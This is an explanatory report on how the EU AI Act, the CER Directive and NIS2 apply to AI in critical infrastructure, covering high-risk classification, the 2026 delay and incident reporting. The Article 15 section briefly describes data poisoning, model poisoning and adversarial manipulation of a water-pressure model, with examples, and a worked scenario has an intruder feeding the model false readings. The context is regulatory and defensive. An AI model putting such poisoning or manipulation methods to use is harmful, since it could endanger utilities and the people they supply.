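# EU rules on AI and critical infrastructure: the AI Act, NIS2 and ENISA's threat reports

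## The EU laws and the agency involved

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals, whose failure would quickly harm many people. Operators in the European Union (EU) use artificial intelligence (AI), and so do some attackers. No single EU law covers both uses. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on AI systems and models. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557) aims to keep essential services running through any kind of crisis, and NIS2 (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) sets cybersecurity duties for operators in listed sectors. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, advises on cybersecurity and reports on threats.

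The rules that apply depend on what the AI does. A water company might use a model to monitor the pressure in a main and close a valve before the pipe bursts. The AI Act treats such a model as high-risk if it counts as a safety component, roughly a part that directly protects the installation and the people near it. The company might also use software that learns the normal traffic on its computer network and raises an alarm at anything unusual. AI used only to defend networks and data falls outside the AI Act's high-risk entry for critical infrastructure, but NIS2 still governs the company's security as a whole. Criminals can also use AI to attack the company, for example by using a chatbot to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. NIS2 requires the company to prepare for intrusions whatever tools the attacker uses, the AI Act places duties on the providers of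 the most capable models, and criminal law applies to the attacker.

### What each law regulates, and who enforces it

The AI Act works much like EU product-safety law. Its duties depend on the AI system and its purpose, and they fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A utility that buys a control system from a vendor is normally a deployer.

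Each member state enforces the Act through market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on sale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. It also has sole authority over AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group makes both. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept other deployers under national supervision and made exceptions, in particular for sectors with their own supervisors. A vendor could therefore answer to the AI Office for a product while the grid operator that runs it answers to a national authority.

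The CER Directive regulates operators rather than products. It covers eleven sectors and replaced a 2008 directive that focused narrowly on energy and transport. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists natural hazards, terrorism, insider threats, sabotage and public health emergencies among the risks an operator must plan for. Roschier's *Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive* notes that national authorities monitor and enforce the directive and can audit and inspect operators.

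NIS2 covers a narrower subject, network and information systems, but applies to more operators. It regulates how an organisation manages cyber risk and mostly doesn't distinguish between technologies, so operators have to secure an AI tool on their network as they would any other system. National authorities again handle enforcement, such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI in France.

ENISA cannot inspect a power company, order it to fix a flaw or fine it. Its permanent mandate comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 (Regulation (EU) 2019/881). It advises the Commission and the member states, drafts certification schemes, runs exercises, supports cooperation between national incident-response teams and publishes threat reports. An operator that suffers a significant incident reports to its national authority or response team, and the member state later sends ENISA a summary with anonymised,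 aggregated data. States also had to tell the agency by 17 January 2025 which entities provide certain digital services on their territory, according to the guide *NIS2 across the EU* (2026). ENISA keeps registers and collects reports, but its knowledge of a given attack on a utility depends heavily on what others pass on.

### Critical, essential and important entities

The two directives classify operators differently. Under the CER Directive, an operator becomes a critical entity when its member state individually identifies it as one. Article 6 sets three conditions, according to Springlex's *CER directive* (2022), an online copy of the legal text. The operator must provide at least one essential service, it must operate and have its critical infrastructure in that state, and an incident must be capable of significantly disrupting essential services. Size is not a fixed criterion. However,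 DLA Piper expects some member states, including Germany and the Czech Republic, to have operators assess themselves.

Whether NIS2 covers an organisation depends mostly on its sector and size, and nobody has to designate it individually. Large organisations in the sectors that the directive calls highly critical, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, are essential entities. A large organisation has at least 250 staff, or both an annual turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Medium-sized organisations in those sectors are usually important entities, as are medium-sized and large ones in a second group of sectors that includes food, chemicals and waste management. Most small organisations fall outside NIS2, but some kinds of body, such as registries of top-level internet domains, count as essential at any size.

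Under NIS2, authorities may inspect an essential entity without evidence of a violation, whereas they act against an important entity once they have evidence that it may be breaking the rules. The maximum fine must be at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for an essential entity, and the higher of €7 million or 1.4% for an important one.

A critical entity under CER is automatically an essential entity under NIS2. This matters most for small operators. A waterworks with 30 employees would normally be too small to fall under NIS2, but if it is the only supplier to a valley and the state identifies it as critical, it goes into the stricter "essential" class rather than the "important" one. DLA Piper warns that such organisations may come under NIS2 without ever having assessed themselves as in scope. An essential entity is not necessarily critical under CER. A large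 electricity retailer is essential because of its sector and headcount, but the state might have no reason to identify it as critical if its customers could switch to a competitor without losing power. Most essential entities are not critical, because NIS2 covers whole size classes while CER covers only operators whose failure would be hard to absorb.

Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. They then have a month to notify each one. CER's duties apply to most entities ten months after notification, so the last entities identified on time would have to comply by about mid-June 2027.

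Some states have missed the deadline for identifying operators. Denmark was still doing so in November, according to Teige's *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (2026), which cites a ministerial reply to the Danish parliament. Other states were late in adopting the necessary law. On 29 April 2026, the Commission took Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to write the directive into national law, which was due by October 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*. Luxembourg's parliament had passed its law the day before. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August, four weeks after the deadline for identifying operators. It is unclear how many of the 27 states have finished the work. An operator's own deadline runs from the day its state notifies it, so one notified in January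 2027 would ordinarily have until November of that year.

### The 2026 delay to the high-risk rules

The AI Act is also behind its original timetable, because lawmakers postponed some of its duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk, and its point 2 covers critical infrastructure. The duties for these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

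The change took effect only six days before the old deadline. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, and the institutions then split off the AI part to get it through in time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives 24 July 2026 as the date of publication and 27 July as the date of entry into force. The firm also points out that the deferral covers only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so most of the transparency rules, for example, still took effect in August 2026.

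If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market, or puts it into service, before the new duties apply, the system is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the preamble that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit met that deadline. For example, a manufacturer that sells its first AI pressure-control unit in November 2027 may still sell identical units to other utilities in 2029 with no added certification.

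Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule seems to cover a city that runs its own traffic-control centre. It is less clear whether it covers a commercial water company owned by a municipality, because the article refers to "public authorities" without mentioning publicly owned companies. Privately owned utilities have no such deadline, so an unchanged system could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it is in use, which can be decades for control equipment in this sector.

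The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the postponement by pointing to delays in setting up national authorities, arrangements for assessing whether systems conform, and technical standards, which would tell providers in concrete terms how to meet the Act's requirements. They argued that applying the duties on the original date risked a significant rise in the cost of compliance. They also chose fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the dates now in the law as the latest possible ones. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

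Digital-rights organisations, including the network EDRi, opposed the package as a retreat from protections that the EU had already agreed. The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported simplification in their joint opinion of January 2026 but were concerned about how postponing the high-risk rules would affect fundamental rights while the technology was developing so fast. The cut-off for exempting existing systems also moves with the start date, so the delay gives providers sixteen more months to bring a system to market and keep that design outside the rules.

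The case for waiting is stronger for some duties than for others. A provider can hardly show that its system is accurate or robust enough until there is an agreed way to measure these qualities. But a deployer does not need a European standard to assign a competent person to oversee a system or to keep its logs, and the amendment postpones those duties too. NIS2 and CER can already apply to utilities, but neither directive contains requirements for a model's accuracy or training data.

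### How far states have adopted NIS2

Those two laws are directives, so they do not bind an operator until its member state has transposed them, that is, turned them into national law. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly across the EU. The deadline for transposing NIS2 was 17 October 2024, and few states met it. The Commission sent formal letters to 23 member states on 28 November 2024, as it announced in *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024). It followed up on 7 May 2025 with formal warnings, called reasoned opinions, to 19 states.

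By March 2026, five member states still had no law transposing NIS2, and of these only Spain had not put a bill before parliament, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). Luxembourg's law took effect on 10 May. In July the Commission took the other four, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the Court of Justice. It asked for a lump sum and daily penalties until each state notifies full transposition, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

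The Netherlands brought its NIS2 and CER laws into force on 15 August 2026, according to the Dutch state's website Digital Government (*Cbw and Wwke enter into force today*, 2026). More than 8,000 organisations are affected. At least 24 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands, now have a NIS2 law.

France is close to transposing NIS2. The National Assembly passed its bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November 2026, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text. According to *Cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliamentary television channel LCP, the bill would raise the number of organisations with reinforced cybersecurity duties from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. Thousands of French organisations that NIS2 was meant to reach in 2024 therefore still had no such duties two years later. In Ireland, the justice minister obtained cabinet approval during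 2026 to publish a transposing bill, as Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reported. Spain had no transposing law when the Commission went to court in July.

Even where national laws implementing NIS2 are in force, their requirements vary. The directive sets a minimum, and Goodwin's *Navigating NIS2* (2025) found that several states were adding their own requirements, some of them stricter. A company running networks in three countries may therefore face three versions of the same duty. The directive may also change. The Commission's digital package of November 2025 included amendments to NIS2, which White & Case described as still under negotiation when the AI part of the package became law. In January 2026, the Commission proposed further amendments in a separate cybersecurity package.

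## When AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk

Under Annex III, point 2 of the AI Act, a stand-alone AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Both conditions, being a safety component and working in listed infrastructure, are harder to apply than they look. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets them in the most detail, but it is neither final nor binding.

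The list in point 2 is shorter than the CER Directive's. For example, hospitals, banks and food companies can be critical entities, but point 2 doesn't cover their AI. Within energy, the Commission leaves out oil and hydrogen. It also leaves out safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and EU laws govern nuclear power. AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still fall under point 2. The Commission reads water "supply" broadly, to include the collection and treatment of waste water. The table gives the Commission's main examples.

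| Sector | Operators covered | High-risk, in the Commission's view | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Cloud and data centres, telecoms networks, domain-name services and others | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Handling fault tickets; predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Road authorities, operators of intelligent transport systems | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy loads on weak bridges; live translation for transport staff | Traffic-flow analytics; predictive maintenance |
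| Water | Drinking-water and waste-water companies | Pressure sensing; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Gas | Producers, suppliers, network and storage operators | None given | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | District heating and cooling | None given | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Generators, suppliers, grid and storage operators, market participants | Guarding a site's perimeter; some grid anomaly detection | Demand and imbalance forecasts; outage warnings; network security monitoring |

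### The definition of a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The Commission gives the example of AI that tunes the burner in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

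The July 2026 amendment to Article 6 kept both tests but added that a component performs a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new paragraph 1a excludes from the high-risk category systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency and convenience. A new paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the old wording was too unclear for providers and risked making too many systems high-risk.

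The amendment narrowed the purpose test but left the failure test largely unchanged. Suppose a water company uses AI to run its pumps at the lowest electricity cost. If a fault could raise the pressure enough to burst a main and flood a street, paragraph 1b makes the system a safety component, whatever its maker designed it for.

Recital 55, in the explanatory preamble to the original Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly. It covers systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A water-pressure monitor qualifies, since water still flows through the main without it. The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The word "directly" appears in the recital but not in Article 3(14) or paragraph 1b, and a recital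 can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The missing guidance was one reason more than 110 EU-based businesses and others lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules. The Commission published its draft on 19 May, seven weeks before the date of the amending regulation, and the draft still quotes the old definition.

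The consultation ran until 23 June, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing for operators by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives no formal adoption date, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply. In early September, the European Commission's public *Critical Infrastructure* page, which lists the examples, still referred to "draft Guidelines". It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

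The Commission first requires that the AI system itself directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, by reducing risks that would otherwise lead to physical harm to people or damage to property. This is stricter than recital 55, under which directly protecting people is enough. A toxic-gas alarm in a sewage works protects the workers but not the pipes, so it fits the recital better than it fits the Commission's wording.

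The system must also perform at least one of six safety functions:

1. detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage;
2. detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglecting it may directly lead to harm;
3. preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something is abnormal;
4. controlling or limiting harm, for example by adjusting how the installation runs;
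5. mitigating the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop;
6. controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

This list omits the failure test. The Commission applies both tests of Article 3(14) to AI in regulated products, but in critical infrastructure it counts a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six functions. The draft would probably exclude the cost-saving pump controller as an optimisation tool, yet paragraph 1b now includes it. The final guidelines will have to resolve this conflict, since the Commission's interpretation cannot narrow the Act.

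The Commission also wants anyone classifying a system to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, though it doesn't say how much weight that should carry. This is reasonable, because a software fault is less dangerous if a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what the software does. But providers have to classify a product before they sell it, and they may not know what backups each customer has.

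The Commission reads the definition as excluding systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. It also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or solely to prevent damage by third parties. The third-party exclusion is hard to reconcile with one of the Commission's electricity examples, in which cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site's perimeter are high-risk, because intruders are third parties.

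Tools used solely for cybersecurity are also excluded. The Commission lists honeypots (decoy systems that lure attackers), software that detects unauthorised access and software that flags suspicious email addresses. In its electricity example, an AI system monitors traffic on a grid operator's communication networks and alerts security staff, but works independently of the equipment that physically controls the grid. A tool that could also trip a breaker or close a valve when it detected an intruder might lose the exclusion, because it would no longer serve only cybersecurity.

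The exclusion of cybersecurity components applies only to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, the Commission accepts that such a component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The difference is hard to justify by risk, since an undetected intrusion at a power station can also cause physical damage. It comes from recital 55, and the operator's general security duties under NIS2 partly compensate for it.

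Article 6(3) also lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. This exemption will rarely apply to critical infrastructure, because the conditions suit office work, such as sorting applications or checking a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies. A pressure controller meets none of them. Software that only puts sensor readings in order for an engineer might qualify, but it would probably not be a safety component in the first place.

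The Commission also reads the exemptions in Article 6(3) narrowly. It rejects every exemption for the fire-alarm system because the alarm prevents direct damage and injury. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a human approve the output, or by splitting one high-risk system into modules that look harmless. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

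### Testing the line on the Commission's examples

Many of the examples depend on whether anything else would prevent physical harm if the AI failed. Predictive maintenance is the clearest case. The list of safety functions includes detecting a need for maintenance, yet the Commission excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs work, because the pipeline's existing safety systems operate independently. These positions are compatible because detecting a worn part is a safety function when a missed fault could lead directly to harm, but not when another safeguard would catch the fault.

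The bridge-load detector is high-risk for the same reason. The Commission calls it an additional component, comparable to an emergency button, but also warns that if it fails, a potential collapse could go undetected. Recital 55 describes this kind of component, which the bridge doesn't need to carry traffic but which may be its only protection against overloading.

The Commission excludes traffic-flow analytics and road-maintenance tools partly because traffic systems can function without them. This reason is confusing because it applies equally to the load detector. The Commission's other reasons are better. The analytics platform doesn't directly trigger changes in traffic management, and the maintenance tool is one of several safeguards.

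The patrol robots are a harder case. The Commission excludes robots that make regular rounds of heating plants because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene. But detection is the first function on its own list, and a water-pressure sensor cannot intervene either. The same reasoning would exclude several systems that the Commission treats as high-risk. The exclusion might be defensible if fixed alarms already covered the plant and the robots only supplemented them, but the Commission does not give that reason.

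Whether grid anomaly detection counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Commission includes a system in the high-risk category if it detects anomalies while the grid is operating and supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. It excludes one that analyses anomalies as a basis for future improvements. The distinction is clear in these examples because the first system helps operators in the control room, while the second helps engineers afterwards.

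But the Commission adds that a system which flags anomalies for a human operator to check merely enriches decision-making, and so lacks a direct safety function. It also excludes a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that staff can switch loads. Both excluded systems seem to support the same kind of live decision as the included one. The Commission describes the outage warning as one precaution among several. This could explain the difference if the included system had no backup, but the Commission doesn't mention backups in that example. Its emphasis on the human operator is also odd, given its general position that human involvement doesn't affect classification. A vendor of anomaly-detection software could not tell from these examples whether its product counts as high-risk.

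The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances, made for intervals such as 15 minutes, can mislead the operator and market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still excludes the forecasting system because the link to harm is not direct. This fits recital 55 and is a fair view of the risk, since grid operators hold reserves to correct ordinary imbalances. Under paragraph 1b, however, the test is whether a failure would endanger health and safety, and the paragraph does not require the link to be direct. The exclusion is therefore harder to defend where an operator relies on the forecast to keep a fragile part of the grid stable than where a bad forecast would normally mean higher costs.

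Live translation between a control centre and drivers is the hardest inclusion to explain, because the tool conveys information and doesn't protect the physical integrity of a road. It makes more sense under the failure test, since a mistranslated instruction could put passengers in danger. The Commission reasons similarly about an intelligent traffic control system and mentions collisions, gridlock and delayed ambulances as possible results of a malfunction, so in practice it sometimes applies a test that it left out of its list.

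### Whether the user must be a critical entity

According to the Commission, even a clear safety component is high-risk under point 2 only if a critical entity uses it, meaning an operator that a member state has identified under the CER Directive. The Commission's reason is that the AI Act uses that directive's definition of critical infrastructure. But the definition covers assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. It includes no condition that a state has identified their operator, so a court could reject the Commission's condition.

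There is a case for limiting the high-risk category to operators that states have identified as critical. Recital 55 is concerned with large-scale danger to life and health, and states are supposed to identify the operators whose failure would do the most damage. Operators also know whether they have been identified, because the state notifies them. But identification depends on how far an incident would disrupt essential services, whereas a safety component is about physical danger. If a town has a second water supplier, a burst main may disrupt the water supply less, but it causes the same flooding.

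The main objection to the Commission's reading is that a product's status depends on its buyer. A pressure controller could be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour, and the supplier might not know which, because an operator may have security reasons to keep its designation confidential. Yet the supplier must classify the product before placing it on the market. A state might also identify a utility as critical after the controller has been installed. If a state is late in identifying its critical operators, it has no high-risk systems under point 2, under that reading, until it does so.

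The Commission replies in paragraph 191 that nobody has to disclose anything. Suppliers may choose to build their products to the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is. A critical entity may demand compliance in its tender or contract without saying why. Other operators may make the same demand for reasons of security, governance or liability, so it doesn't necessarily reveal that the buyer is a critical entity. The Commission adds that infrastructure contracts often include confidentiality safeguards.

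This is a good answer on secrecy, provided that enough non-critical operators ask for compliant products, but it is weaker on legal certainty, because a supplier that "may choose" to comply still needs to know whether choosing not to would break the law. The Commission refers in one place to systems "used by" a critical entity and elsewhere to systems intended for use by one. If the intended use determines whether a system is high-risk, a supplier could state in its instructions that a product is not for critical entities. A critical utility that used it anyway might then take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 places them on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That would be workable, but it would leave the utility with the risk, and the Commission doesn't spell it out for infrastructure.

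Building everything to the stricter requirements also costs money, and suppliers would pass some of that cost on to small utilities that the rules are meant to spare. It is also hard to do for now, because only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month. The Commission could instead drop the identification condition and ask only whether the infrastructure is necessary for an essential service. Suppliers could more easily judge this from a product's purpose, but the rules would cover many more small operators.

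### AI in regulated products

A system outside point 2 can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which applies whoever the user is, even a small waterworks that no state regards as critical. The AI must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The Commission's examples include AI that predicts runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggers a shutdown, and AI that monitors gas concentrations where there is a risk of explosion. Since July, an assessment required only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts. If a system falls under both Annex III and the product laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

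For some products, including trains, aircraft and road vehicles, the AI Act's requirements apply mainly through sector-specific law. The July amendment added machinery to this group. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until the matching machinery rules apply. They describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not apply the emergency brake, and warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could leave such systems outside the high-risk category. The present definition covers that brake under both tests, because it is meant to prevent a collision and its failure could injure someone.

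## How AI Act and NIS2 duties apply to the same operator

A water company that installs a pressure sensor classed as high-risk under the AI Act has to follow both that law and NIS2. The AI Act regulates the sensor and places most duties on its vendor, while NIS2 makes the company responsible for the security of its whole network, including the sensor. NIS2 already applies in states that have transposed it, whereas the AI Act's duties for such a sensor start in December 2027.

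### The vendor's and the utility's duties under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must make sure it meets Articles 9 to 15 of the original text of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), train and test it on suitable data (Article 10) and write technical documentation (Article 11). The system must log events automatically (Article 12), come with instructions that explain its limits (Article 13) and allow a person to oversee and stop it (Article 14).

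Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's online copy of Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup. Robustness here means that the output stays reliable when conditions change. The 2025 paper *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended output. A drought that pushes water pressure below anything in the training data would be a non-adversarial cause.

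Article 15(5) names several kinds of deliberate attack. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. Someone with access to a utility's archive might relabel the hours before past pipe bursts as normal, and a model trained on those records would learn to ignore the warning signs. Model poisoning corrupts a pre-trained component the vendor uses, so the product can be compromised even if the vendor's own data is clean. Adversarial examples manipulate the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Small changes to readings from several points along a main could keep the model's estimate in the safe range while the real pressure rises. The article also covers confidentiality attacks, which extract information from a model, and flaws in the model itself.

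The provider must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". The article sets no threshold, and until standards exist the provider largely decides which measures are enough. The provider also assesses its own system. According to the preamble to the July 2026 amendment, biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems in Annex III that can need an outside assessment. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, but no independent body tests the sensor before a utility relies on it.

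Critical infrastructure gets special treatment in three other ways. Providers register these systems at national level, as the law firm Steptoe points out, whereas most other Annex III systems go into an EU database. This makes it harder for attackers to find out which safety systems are in use, but also for outsiders to check vendors' claims. Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, exempts critical infrastructure. The amendment keeps these systems under national supervision, even if the vendor builds them on its own general-purpose model.

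The utility, as deployer, has fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and representative. It must also tell its workers before using such a system in the workplace.

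If the utility has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority and stop using the system. Stopping could be dangerous if the system is the only thing protecting a main from bursting, so the utility needs a fallback. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require the utility to have one, but NIS2 requires plans for business continuity.

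The maximum fine for breaching these AI Act duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The July amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. NIS2 therefore poses the greater financial risk for smaller operators. A privately owned utility with 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million would face a fine of at most €1.2 million under the AI Act. If its member state has identified it as critical, it is an essential entity under NIS2, and the maximum NIS2 fine must be at least €10 million.

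### What NIS2 requires of the operator

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2022), known as NIS2, doesn't mention AI in its articles, but Article 21 covers all the network and information systems that an operator uses for its operations or services, including a pressure model or a billing chatbot. The preamble mentions AI as a tool for defenders. Under recital 51, states should encourage its use in detecting and preventing attacks, and under recital 89, operators should adopt it where appropriate. Operators have no duty under either recital to buy such tools, but they must secure any they do buy.

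Article 21 of NIS2 lists ten kinds of measure, including incident handling, backups, access control and staff training. They must be proportionate to the operator's size and exposure to risk, and cover all hazards, including attacks, system failures and human error. For AI, the most important are probably supply-chain security and vulnerability handling, because a utility rarely builds its own models.

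NIS2 requires the operator to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. The utility would have to ask the sensor vendor where the training data came from and who can change the model remotely. The duty covers only direct suppliers. If the vendor built the sensor on another company's model, the utility could also consider that company under recital 85, but it doesn't have to.

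The AI Act's duties extend further down the supply chain. Under Article 25(4), the vendor of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model or other components, setting out the information and technical access the vendor needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The instructions the vendor must write under Article 13 also give the utility much of the information it needs for its own NIS2 check.

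Vulnerability handling is harder for AI than for ordinary software. A supplier can often fix a coding error with a patch, but a model that attackers can mislead may need retraining, which can take much longer. In the meantime, the utility could reduce the harm, for example by mechanically limiting how fast a valve closes.

In 2023, ENISA studied a comparable system, AI that forecasts demand on electricity grids, and set out its parts, the threats to it and possible controls. The forecasts depend on meter readings, weather data and records of past consumption, so this data needs protection as well as the server. Under Article 21 of NIS2, a grid operator might restrict who can edit the records, compare incoming data with a second source and keep an earlier version of the model as a fallback. The Commission's draft guidelines don't treat demand forecasting as high-risk, so the vendor would have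 no duties under Article 15 of the AI Act. The security of the forecast would then depend largely on the operator's compliance with NIS2.

ENISA's 2025 implementation guidance is less directly relevant to utilities because it explains the detailed rules that the Commission adopted for digital companies such as cloud providers. A water company can borrow from it, but the company's binding duties come from the general wording of Article 21 of NIS2 and from national law.

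Under Article 20 of NIS2, senior managers must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and they can be held liable for breaches. If an essential entity other than a public administration body ignores orders to fix a problem, the authorities can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily barred from managing it. The AI Act has no comparable rule for deployers' managers.

### An example: falsified pressure readings at a water utility

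Suppose a utility identified as critical installs a new AI pressure sensor in January 2028. The sensor closes a valve when it predicts a dangerous surge. In March, an intruder enters the network and feeds the sensor false readings, so the valve closes and a town loses its water supply. The utility discovers the attack at 8:00 on Monday 6 March.

It must report to its national incident-response team or NIS2 authority if the incident is significant. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the service or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others. A town without water would normally meet this test. The utility then has three deadlines:

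- By 8:00 on Tuesday, it sends an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
- By 8:00 on Thursday, it sends a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces of the intruder.
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the effects and the measures taken.

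The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible and give advice if the utility asks. The utility informs its customers where appropriate. The CER Directive has its own 24-hour notification but leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. NIS2 authorities pass the information to their CER counterparts.

The AI Act requires a report only for a serious incident, which means the harm must have happened. If the water supply is restored by evening and nobody has been hurt, the utility may have nothing to report under the AI Act, even though it must complete all three NIS2 steps.

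If the sudden closure bursts a main and floods homes, the serious damage to property makes the incident reportable within 15 days. If someone dies, the limit is 10 days. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible, including contaminated water and the loss of specialised equipment that isn't readily available. The two-day limit could therefore apply if the loss of pressure drew polluted groundwater into the pipes. Even if it isn't yet clear whether the damage is irreversible, the Commission expects an initial report.

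The vendor, as provider, sends this report to the market surveillance authority of the state where the incident happened. The utility must tell the vendor immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then tell the importer or distributor and the authority. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the utility takes over the vendor's reporting duties. By then the two days allowed for the report may be almost over, because the European Commission's *Article 73* counts them from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear from that wording whether the vendor's time starts on Monday, when the utility found out, or on Tuesday, when the vendor did.

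It is also debatable whether a successful attack is an incident "of an AI system", since the sensor did what it was designed to do with the data it received. But Article 15 requires it to withstand manipulation by outsiders, so a sensor that accepts crude false readings has arguably failed. The case for calling the attack an AI incident would be weaker if the intruder had stolen an engineer's password and closed the valve directly, because the AI would have played no part.

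The two laws could also conflict during the repair. The utility wants a quick fix, and NIS2 requires it to handle the incident and restore the service. But the AI Act requires the vendor, during its investigation, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. The vendor doesn't need the authorities' permission, so this should cause little delay if the utility copies the logs before anyone installs an update.

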